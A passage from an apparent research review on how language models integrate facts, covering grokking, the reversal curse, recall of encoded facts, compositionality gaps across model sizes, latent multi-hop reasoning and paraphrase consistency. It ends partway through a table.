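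Wang, Yue and colleagues kept training on the same text past the point where the model would ordinarily seem to have memorised it and have nothing more to learn from it. Accuracy on new combinations eventually came close to 100%, after around 50 times as many steps as the model had needed to fit the training data. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

The ratio of combined facts to single facts strongly affected how long this took. With 18 combined facts for each single one, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the whole dataset while keeping the ratio fixed did not speed this up. Larger models needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern.

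The improvement did not extend to the 5% of facts that the researchers had kept out of all the combinations in training. The model saw these facts only on their own, and even after 2 million steps it could not combine them. When the task was to compare the attributes of two entities, however, the skill did extend to facts that the model had never used in a comparison. A comparison doesn't need the result of one lookup to find the other, so the model can do both lookups in the same layers.

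Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, repeated the experiment but tested the two positions in a chain separately. After long training, the model could answer where Russ's spouse was born even if it had seen "Russ is married to Hay" only as a single fact, as long as it had seen Hay's birthplace as the second half of other combinations. If it had seen Hay's birthplace only as a single fact, it never could, whatever it had learned about the marriage.

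This agrees with Johnston and colleagues' finding that a transformer makes the second copy of a fact only when its training text uses the fact as a second step. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by running the input through the same layers twice, so the second lookup used the same parameters as the first. The model then succeeded with all the combinations, including those in which it had seen each fact only on its own.

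He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* whether a model that shares its layers in this way can also combine facts it learns later. They trained models until the models could combine the original 40,000 facts, then fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old ones to prevent forgetting. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first step in a chain with an old fact as the second, but they failed when the new fact was the second step, even though their middle layers had correctly found the bridge entity. To use new facts as the second step, the models needed either another long period of training or many more examples that combined them.

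He and colleagues also produced models whose scores rose late in training, as in grokking, but whose middle layers showed no sign of the bridge entity. These models memorised the new facts but could not combine them at all, so a high score on the original questions did not guarantee that a model had learned a skill it could apply elsewhere.

Conditions in commercial pretraining are also far from those that produce grokking. The training text seldom contains seven combined facts for each individual fact, and developers do not usually train a model on all of it hundreds of times.

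### More parameters for the same facts

Having more parameters than the facts require can even make inference worse. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models of many sizes on fixed knowledge graphs, which are sets of facts that each link two entities by a relation, such as "DC is the capital of the USA". They withheld some links and tested whether the models could infer them from the rest. For instance, if one place neighbours another and the second is in a certain country, the first probably is too. Each question offered ten answers.

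The researchers began with a real graph of 310,116 facts about 14,505 entities, taken from the Freebase database. Larger models fitted the training facts better. But with long training, the error on facts withheld from training followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then rising as models grew. The pattern was clearest when the researchers replaced all the names with random numbers, and noisier when they wrote the facts as English sentences.

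The U-shape came from overfitting. The larger models went on to fit details of the training facts that did not help them infer the missing ones. When the researchers took the best point in each training run instead of the last, larger models could match the smaller ones. The result therefore shows that, for a fixed set of facts, more parameters stop helping beyond a certain size, but it does not show that large models are worse at inference.

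To predict this size, Wang, Tan and colleagues measured how complicated a graph is to search:

H = N (log λ + R),

where N is the number of entities, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked, and R is the average uncertainty about which relation comes next on a random walk through the graph. The term log λ measures how much choice there is about which entity to visit next, so H is high for a large graph with many possible routes. Across their artificial graphs, the best size grew by about 124 parameters for each additional bit of H. A graph with a million bits would need a model with about 124 million parameters. The same line came close to the best size they found for the Freebase graph.

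This formula applies to models that train on a graph many times. The researchers used batches of 1,024 facts and ran most of their experiments for 10,000 steps, enough to go through the Freebase graph about 33 times. Developers of commercial models usually add text as they add parameters. In these experiments, giving the models more facts from a graph raised both their accuracy on the missing links and the size at which they did best.

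### Are invented facts too artificial?

The failures in these experiments may result from the unusual way the facts are taught, and may tell us little about ordinary pretraining. People write about real facts in many ways and connect them to many other facts. The experiments teach invented facts either by briefly fine-tuning a model on template sentences or by training it on a toy dataset that contains only invented facts.

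For reversal, the objection is fairly weak, because very different kinds of training give the same result. The failure appears after fine-tuning and also in models that Zhu and colleagues trained from scratch. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and found that they failed completely to reverse the facts. Roger Grosse and colleagues provide evidence from natural text, by estimating how much individual training examples influence what a pretrained model writes. As Berglund and colleagues report, examples that had the two items in the same order as the question were far more influential than examples with them in the opposite order. Grosse's method depends on several approximations, and the models were private, but it does not rely on invented facts or fine-tuning.

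The objection is stronger for composition, and Balesni and colleagues tested it directly. They taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that connected fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". Then they asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. To answer, the model had to combine the invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining, that Martin Odersky created Scala.

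Across 17 sets of such facts, the model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It gave the right latent answer to about 20% of the combined questions. Assuming it could answer only when it knew both facts, it succeeded in about 30% of the cases where it could have, a compositionality gap of about 70%. This gap is large, but it is far from total failure. No shortcut can explain the successes, because no text had mentioned Nadia together with Odersky. The experiments in which both facts were invented therefore make latent composition look harder than it is for real knowledge.

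Balesni and colleagues do not know why one real fact makes such a difference. They ruled out the learning rate, the length of training and the number of wordings. Models can combine a fact learned in pretraining with one learned in fine-tuning, which would be surprising if the explanation were that the two stages store facts differently.

The grokking experiments suggest another possible explanation, which is the order of the facts. In all 17 sets, the invented fact came first and the real fact second, and He and colleagues found that a model can use a new fact at once when it comes first. Facts about Scala probably appeared as second steps many times in pretraining text, whereas Hay's birthplace never did. If this explanation is right, a model should do much worse when the real fact comes first and the invented one second. The 17 sets do not include that case, and the models in the grokking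 experiments were so small and specialised that the comparison is only suggestive.

If it does hold, invented facts are a reasonable model of obscure or recent real ones, which few documents mention and seldom combine with anything else, but a poor model of well-known facts such as the capital of France, which will have appeared in the training text in both directions and in many contexts. Experiments with invented facts cannot measure what share of a large model's knowledge is of each kind.

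These experiments also provide little evidence about how latent composition changes with model size when it does work. Balesni and colleagues ran the experiment with one real fact on only the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and they say it remains unclear whether larger models would do better.

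## Recalling real facts in both directions

GPT-4's failure to name Tom Cruise when given his mother's name is an example from an early test of reversal on real facts. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for the child. It succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they asked each question ten times and counted a single right answer as a success.

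The 79% is a share of all the parents the researchers asked about, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. GPT-4 therefore failed in reverse on about two-thirds of the facts it knew in the forward direction.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal personal information, which could explain part of this result. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Meta's first Llama models, which had no further training after pretraining. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child.

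### Rare names

A more serious objection is that the two questions don't give the model equally good cues. Tom Cruise's name appears in a vast amount of text and his mother's in very little, so a model might struggle with any question that gives only her name. The questions also differ in how many correct answers they can have, because a person has one mother but a mother can have several children.

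He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, tested the effect of rarity. They used the OLMo 2 models from the research institute Ai2 because Ai2 publishes training text for its models, and they counted how often each name occurred in 11 terabytes of this text. To make the two directions equivalent, they chose relations that hold in both directions, such as marriage, and asked yes/no questions like "Is A married to B?" Each fact had up to 36 versions, using different forms of the two names, and they counted a "yes" to any version as recognising the fact.

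The 32-billion-parameter model recognised marriages between a famous and an obscure person more often when the famous name came first. When one spouse's name occurred more than 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000 times, it recognised 71% of marriages with the famous name first and 45% with the obscure name first. These couples came from database entries that listed the famous spouse first. For couples listed the other way round, the figures were 66% and 42%. When both names were common, it recognised 67% in either order.

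The objection is partly right, because the asymmetry depends on how common the names are and disappears when both are common. But a poor cue can't be the whole explanation, since every question contained both names and only their order changed. He and colleagues suspect that writers usually put the better-known person first, so the model has seldom seen the fact in the other order. This remains a conjecture, because they counted how often the names appeared but not how often sentences used each order.

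### Separating storage from recall

The most informative test on real facts is WikiProfile, which Calderon and colleagues built from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. They tested 13 models on its 2,150 facts. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has two encoding questions, which supply the start of the passage, and four recall questions, which don't. For this fact, the direct questions ask for the bassist and the reverse questions ask for the band. Each recall question also has a multiple-choice version.

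Direct questions follow the order of the Wikipedia text, which mentions the band before the bassist. Reverse questions often need extra detail to have a single answer. Many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so one question about the 18th festival specifies the film "directed by Paola Cortellesi". A language model wrote the questions and checked them against web searches, and the researchers dropped a fact unless both its questions were suitable. This makes the reverse questions fairer than asking for a parent's child, but limits the test to facts that work as questions in both directions.

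The table shows results for nine of the models, run without thinking. A fact counts as recalled only if the model has encoded it and passes all four recall questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Encoded (% of facts) | Recalled (% of facts) | Encoded but not recalled (% of facts) | Share of encoded facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 6% |
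| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 31.1 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 74% |

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them. Nearly all their errors were on facts they could reproduce when given the passage.

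### Whether recall improves with size

The effect of size is clearest in Gemma 3, a family of downloadable models from Google. The share of facts that the model had failed to encode fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version. Facts that were encoded but could not be recalled made up about 14% of the smallest model's errors and 63% of the largest model's. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger Gemma 3 models store more but are not necessarily better at accessing what they store.

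The smallest model recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled 47% (last column of the table). The number of recall failures rose mainly because larger models had encoded more facts, and only encoded facts can count as recall failures. Since recall requires right answers in both directions and both wordings, the higher recall rate is also evidence that larger models have more integrated knowledge.

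The true improvement might be larger or smaller than these figures. The facts that only the 27-billion-parameter model had encoded are probably more obscure than the ones all four sizes shared, so its improvement on the shared facts may be greater. But a small model may pass the encoding test on some facts by guessing from the passage, then fail to recall them because it never stored them. If the larger models saw more training text, that may also explain some of the gain.

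GPT-5 recalled a smaller share of its encoded facts than the older GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.2 recalled a smaller share than GPT-5. The decline may have more to do with training than with size, which OpenAI does not publish. GPT-5 normally thinks before it answers, but the researchers kept its thinking to a minimum for this comparison, so it may have been working in a way it was not trained for. Within a generation, the full models did better than the cheaper "mini" versions. GPT-4.1 recalled 69% of its encoded facts, while GPT-4.1-mini recalled 49%.

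### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a 5-point difference. But it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones, a 21-point difference. The other models showed the same pattern, except for the three smallest Gemma models, which often had not encoded the rare facts.

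The researchers conclude that for the best models, rare facts are mostly a problem of recall. This is true by number of errors, since Gemini 3 Pro had encoded about six in seven of the rare facts it missed. But rarity still affects encoding. The model was 11 times as likely to have failed to encode a rare fact as a popular one, and only 2.4 times as likely to be unable to recall an encoded fact if it was rare. Encoding failures have become uncommon, so the gap in encoding rates between rare and popular facts is small, but this partly reflects how easy the encoding test is.

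Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, because a page with few views can describe something that thousands of other documents mention.

### The gap between directions

For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. All 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the reverse questions. Changing the wording had no significant effect.

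This gap could have come from analyzing only encoded facts, because the questions that test encoding have the same answers as the direct questions. The researchers did not test encoding in reverse because the passage often gives away the answer, frequently in the page title. But reverse questions were still substantially harder when the researchers included all the facts, and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places.

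The gap is much smaller than in the celebrity test, but comparing the two results doesn't measure progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because the tests differ. A reverse question in WikiProfile usually gives more information than a parent's name does. WikiProfile's scoring is stricter, though, because a model has to be right in most of its eight attempts at each wording, while the celebrity test required only one correct answer in ten attempts.

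Reversal does not explain all the recall failures. GPT-5 missed about 17% of its encoded facts even when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text. Of the facts that the larger models failed to recall, they missed 40–50% only in reverse and 15–30% in both directions. In the smaller models, the most common failure was missing a fact in both directions.

The share of encoded facts that the Gemma models could answer in both directions rose at every step in size, so their reversal did not get worse with size. A gap between directions can still appear as models improve, because they learn to answer many facts in the direct order first and still fail on them in reverse. A model that recalls almost nothing has no such gap because it fails in both directions.

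The results of He and colleagues are consistent with this, though they cover only two model sizes. For marriages between a famous and an obscure person, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model recognised about 2.3 times as many with the famous name first as with the obscure name first. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the ratio was about 1.6. Such ratios tend to shrink as scores rise, so the larger model's ratio may be lower partly because it recognised more marriages overall.

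None of these tests shows that larger models are better at inferring the converse of a fact. The larger versions of GPT-3 were no better at this when the facts were invented, so the higher scores here probably come from real facts that appear in both orders in the training text. Berglund and colleagues similarly suggested in 2023 that large and varied training sets might hide the reversal failure except on facts that people rarely write in reverse.

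No reversal test found so far includes models newer than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed in later models.

### Whether recognition shows a two-way link

The gap between directions disappeared when Calderon and colleagues gave the models four possible answers to choose from. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The researchers argue that a model with no link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money should fail in any format. They think the model has the link but can't always use it, much as Lucille could recognise Gretl's name but not recall it.

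But a model could also pass this test with a link in only one direction, from band to bassist. The options include "Love and Money", which the open question doesn't mention, so the model can recall the bassist of each band listed and pick the band whose bassist is Paterson.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide evidence that models do something like this. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on facts about the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments, some with the name first and others with the description first. The table shows how well the models named a celebrity from a description. Open-question scores measure word overlap with the right answer, and guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

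| Order in the training text | Open question (score out of 100) | Four options (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4 | 65–78 |
| Description first | 85–94 | 22–31 |

In the first row, as in WikiProfile, the models could pick out names they could not produce. The second row is much stranger, because these models could readily produce the right name when asked an open question but did about as well as guessing when the same name was one of four options.

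Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they told four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing a name, most of the facts the models wrote had a name as the subject. One model had learned that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him. Starting from names works only if the training text put the name before the description, because only then can the model recall each person's description from the name and compare it with the question.

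A two-way link would have helped in both cases, and so would a vague memory that a name and a description had occurred together. Such a memory might otherwise explain how the models chose the right option, though the researchers point out that the second row is evidence against it as a full explanation. They still interpret the success in the first row as a sign that models understand that the person and the description are equivalent, and they describe the reversal failure as a failure of backward recall. But matching each name to a description requires only forward recall, so their results fit the one-way explanation at least as well.

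The models learned these invented facts in a short period of fine-tuning, and a real fact may have left links in both directions. But Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so it was not confined to small models. It also persisted when training ran for 20 passes through the text instead of three.

Models also don't always recognise real facts equally well in both directions. The yes/no questions about marriages gave the model both names, but it was much less likely to recognise a marriage when the obscure name came first. Multiple choice may hide this kind of weakness because the model only has to prefer the right option to three wrong ones, whereas to answer "yes" it has to accept the statement itself.

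### Storage against access

The title of WikiProfile's paper contrasts "empty shelves", facts a model hasn't stored, with "lost keys", stored facts it can't always retrieve. Lost keys is a good description of failures on direct questions. A model that completes the sentence about Love and Money with Paterson's name, but can't name the bassist without the passage, has stored the fact in some form but needs the right context to retrieve it.

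The evidence is weaker for reverse questions. The encoding test shows only that the model can recall the bassist from the band. If it can't recall the band from the bassist, it may be unable to access a link it has stored, or it may never have stored a link in that direction. The reversal theorem describes a model that never stored the link. Calderon and colleagues would count both cases as failures of recall.

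Correct answers in both directions don't prove that a model's knowledge is integrated. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts in training, and found signs that they stored the two directions as separate entries. GPT-5's 74% on reverse questions could likewise come from separately stored facts, learned from text that states them in reverse order. Thinking reduces its gap between directions from 9 points to 2, but this is consistent with both integrated and separate storage, because a model that writes out possible answers can use them as cues to recall the fact in the forward direction.

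## Combining two known facts without written steps

Larger models recall a greater share of the single facts they have stored, but they aren't necessarily better at combining two of them. Researchers usually test this ability by making the model answer directly, without first writing down the bridge entity, which links the two facts.

Ofir Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in 2022 on the GPT-3 family of models. As Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the test, it used full-sentence questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. Larger models improved faster on single questions than on combined ones, and the gap did not shrink, according to Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*

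Both findings are what one would expect if larger models know more facts but are no better at combining them.

### Finding the bridge entity and using it

Yang and colleagues wanted to know which of the two steps was limiting larger models. They examined the internal computations of three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

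To test the first step, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into probabilities for the next word. They then replaced the song with "Thriller", by a different singer, and checked whether "Stevie" was more probable with "Superstition". A model that did not use the song would pass half the time. In another version, they kept the song and changed the relation from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of".

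For the second step, they slightly shifted the model's internal state in the direction that made "Stevie" more probable. If the model was using the bridge entity, its predictions for the full prompt should have moved closer to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again 50%. The table gives the share of prompts that passed at the layer where that share was highest.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
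|---|---|---|---|
| First step, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The largest model identified the singer more often than the smaller models did, but it was no more likely to use his identity to find his mother. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is why the gap in GPT-3 did not shrink with scale.

The results behind these averages varied widely by kind of question. When asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, all three models passed the second-step test more than 80% of the time. But the smallest model reached that level on only ten of the 52 kinds of question, and the largest on only five.

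The second-step test could also miss a real improvement. It measures whether strengthening the bridge entity helps, and a model that already fully uses it has little left to gain. The researchers also note that they tracked one route through one layer at a time, so the models may combine facts in ways the test doesn't detect.

Models' mistakes are more direct evidence of trouble with the second step. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 pairs of famous facts. The models knew nearly every fact but answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 combined questions, depending on the model and the wording. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

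Zhang and colleagues explain this kind of failure using small transformers they trained from scratch. When a model learns Denmark's capital as a single fact, its lower layers can retrieve "Copenhagen", and its upper layers only have to turn that result into output. In the combined question, the upper layers receive "Denmark" and have to retrieve the capital themselves, which training on the single fact did not prepare them to do. The researchers then trained the upper layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This substantially improved the models' answers to the combined questions they had been failing, although this training included no combined questions. If large models work the same way, adding parameters will not by itself fix the second step.

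### The gap in newer model families

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) still cites the GPT-3 and Llama 2 results as evidence that increasing size alone does not close the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap narrowed with size in two newer families, though it did not close. In Llama 3, it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, and in Ai2's OLMo 2, from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion.

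The gains shrank as the models grew, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. That comparison doesn't isolate size, because the larger model had also been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Still, two leading models from 2024 did no better, with gaps of 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

These figures come from four tasks with 100 examples each. Only two of the tasks involve facts about the world: finding the birth year of a book's author, and finding the capital of the country that contains a given park. The other two involve translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the sum.

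If a model could do every step in 200 of the 400 questions, a measured gap of 40% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The test could miss a small gain between the two largest Llamas, but the fall from 72% to 39% is much too large to be due to chance.

The format of the questions may explain some of that fall. Khandelwal and Pavlick showed the model ten book titles, each followed by its author's birth year, and then an eleventh title, without saying what the years were. The model had to infer this from the examples, and a failure to do so would count as a failure to combine facts. Larger models are generally better at inferring a task from examples, so their gap could shrink even if they were no better at combining facts.

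### More text at a similar size

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on the effect of pretraining text. The paper tests GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MQuAKE, a set of questions that each combine up to four real facts. It sorts the questions by whether the model knew all the facts and whether it got the combined answer right. The gaps below are calculated from the paper's counts.

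| Facts joined | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% (298 of 531) | 41% (420 of 1,029) |
| 3 | 73% (366 of 499) | 59% (477 of 807) |
| 4 | 81% (178 of 220) | 59% (397 of 672) |

Llama 3 knew all the facts for about twice as many questions, and it combined them more often at every length. The models are close in size, but Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text, so most of the improvement probably comes from the extra text and other changes in training. That would fit the theoretical argument that integration depends more on text than on parameters. But more text also contains more shortcuts, and MQuAKE does little to exclude them.

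### Ruling out shortcuts

Some shortcuts are hard to spot. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could correctly answer "the United States" because her name often appears near the country's name, without recalling that she was born in 1984.

The team that studied Llama 2 later built a test called SOCRATES to exclude such cases. They left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training text, and questions that models could answer by guessing. They then tested 41 models on the remaining 7,232 questions. The exclusion can only be approximate, because outsiders can't search the training text of commercial models.

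The best models combined facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5–6% when it was a year. The result for countries is strong evidence that models can combine real facts without shortcuts. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama could likewise combine an invented fact with a real one.

Countries may be easier because facts about them appear as a second step in so much text. Articles about people, companies and buildings often mention the capital, language or currency of the country concerned, but few go from a person's birth year to other events of that year. This would match the experiments with invented facts, in which models could use a fact as a second step only if it had appeared as one in the training text.

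Larger models did only marginally better on SOCRATES. But the ability to combine facts emerged during pretraining, which is evidence that it grows with the amount of text a model has processed.

### Why the studies disagree about size

As models in the same family get larger, the gap stays flat in GPT-3, falls by nearly half in Llama 3, and hardly changes in SOCRATES. Some of this disagreement must come from the tests, because models of the same size can have very different gaps on different questions. The table compares results for Llama 3 models.

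| Parameters | Questions | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 pairs of famous facts | *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* | about 40% |
| 1 billion | Four tasks taught by example | Khandelwal and Pavlick | 72% |
| 8 billion | Two-fact questions from MQuAKE | Liu and colleagues | 41% |
| 8 billion | One invented fact and one real one | Balesni and colleagues | about 70% |
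| 405 billion | Four tasks taught by example | Khandelwal and Pavlick | 39% |

A 1-billion-parameter model has about the same gap on famous facts as a 405-billion-parameter model has on the four tasks. The choice of questions therefore matters at least as much as size does over this range. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a wider set of 18 tasks, and its gap ranged from 20% to 100%. The model did not get the most combined answers right on the tasks whose individual steps it could do most often.

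An average over different kinds of question depends heavily on the mix. With the best SOCRATES scores, the gap would be nearly 60% on a test with equal numbers of country and year questions, but less than 30% on one with nine country questions for every year question. Two researchers could therefore measure the same model correctly and reach opposite conclusions about whether it can combine facts.

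Shortcuts probably inflate both the scores and the trend, since larger models learn more shortcuts from the same text. This could explain why the trend is marginal on SOCRATES but clear on the four tasks, which Khandelwal and Pavlick did not screen for shortcuts.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) raises a different problem. A model can answer a single question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of recalling each of two facts whenever it needs them, and always combines them when it recalls both. It will recall both on only 64% of combined questions, so it will show a 36% gap even where it answered both single questions correctly. The paper proposes first checking that the model gives the same correct answer to several wordings of each single question.

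Unreliable recall could also create a false trend. If a larger model recalled each fact correctly 95% of the time, the apparent gap would fall to about 10%, even if both models combined facts perfectly. The tests on real facts suggest this is a realistic worry, since larger Gemma 3 models were much more likely to recall an encoded fact across all four questions about it. Some of the fall in the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 gaps may therefore reflect more dependable recall of single facts, which is a different form of integration from composition.

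One bias works against the larger models, because their gaps also include questions about more obscure facts. None of these studies reports the gap for only the questions whose facts are known to models of every size, so the improvement on those questions could be greater than the published improvement.

### Measurements on models from 2025 and 2026

*ImplicitHop* tested large models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with thinking turned off. It drew its facts from Wikidata, a public database, using 30 relations such as director and birth year. To limit shortcuts, it dropped any chain of facts in which Wikidata directly linked two non-adjacent items. It counted a chain only if the model had answered a separate question about each fact in it.

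The models had a gap of 36–63% when they had to combine two facts from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, they combined them every time, even though the test had replaced all the names with invented ones and added 16 irrelevant chains. So they could follow two links without writing anything down, but had difficulty retrieving the facts from their parameters while doing so.

Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from 2024, succeeded on about 41% of the four-fact questions in MQuAKE, while these models succeeded on at most 12% of questions that required four facts from memory. The smaller model seems unlikely to be better at combining facts, so many of the MQuAKE answers were probably easier to guess or to reach by a shortcut.

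Even following links between stated facts seems to require a fairly large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained its own models, gave them three people's birth years, and told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. Asked for the birth year of one of the other people, most models did no better than the 33% expected from guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Scale does produce the first signs of composition here, but the facts were in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how well larger models combine facts from memory.

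*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports the clearest improvement between generations of commercial models. A typical question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts would mention Tesla and radon together, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

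GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-fact questions, they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-fact questions. The 60% score is striking because the bridge entities in these questions are mostly numbers, which seem closer to the years that models did poorly with on SOCRATES than to countries.

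These accuracies cover all the questions, so GPT-4's low score may partly reflect facts it did not know. Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the single facts, and it knew 99.7% of them. Yet it did worse on the combined questions than the older Opus 4.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depended on filler, which was the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question. Filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute before it has to answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's score on two facts fell from 60% to 46%, and Opus 4's fell from 31% to 17%. Gemini's scores are also somewhat uncertain because users can't turn off its thinking. Greenblatt discarded any response with visible reasoning, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

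The results here also depended on which facts the test used. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, cutting Gemini's lead from 29 points to 1. All the questions came from a small number of templates.

Another of Greenblatt's tests requires models to recall two facts and add them, rather than use one fact to find another. Leo Gao had predicted in January 2023 that future models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps. One of his test questions was to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0%.

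When the question asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum, Opus 4.5's score fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 36.0%. A model can recall two facts at the same time and then add them, but to name the element it has to finish the addition and then use the result to look up another fact. The drop is consistent with the earlier evidence that models do worst when they first have to work out what to look up. It also resembles the finding from grokking experiments that comparing two items is easier than chaining two facts.

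Newer models may be able to combine more facts. In an informal test from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6 Astra, could do roughly four to five steps without written reasoning, including some that needed fairly rare facts. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, could do two to three. The author chose the examples, so these are impressions of what the models can do at their best and aren't comparable to the average scores from *ImplicitHop*.

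The post's author suspects that looping, in which a model runs its input through the same layers more than once, especially helps with this kind of question because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Looping also allowed the small transformers trained by Zhang and colleagues to use facts as second steps when those facts had only appeared on their own in training. If looping is the reason for the improvement, the improvement came from a change in how the model uses its parameters, and a larger model without looping might not have shown it.

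## Consistency across wordings, languages and related claims

Rewording a question should be the easiest of these tests. "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" both go from the programme to the channel, so a model doesn't have to reverse a link or find a bridge entity. Translating the question also keeps that direction, but changes nearly every word. Related claims are harder because many separate answers must not conflict. For example, a model that assigns a 90% probability to Oslo being in Norway shouldn't assign 30% to it being in Sweden.

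### Rewording a question

The *Homeland* example comes from ParaRel, a test that Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations such as "born in", an average of between eight and nine wordings per relation. They measured agreement on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer and let the models choose only among answers that occur in the data for each relation.

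The table compares the smaller and larger versions of three early model families. Agreement is the percentage of pairs of wordings that get the same answer.

| Family | Agreement overall | Facts right in at least one wording (%) | Agreement on those facts | Agreement on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.5 → 61.1 | 63.0 → 65.7 | 63.8 → 65.2 | 46.5 → 48.1 |
| RoBERTa | 52.1 → 56.3 | 56.2 → 60.1 | 56.3 → 60.5 | 43.9 → 46.8 |
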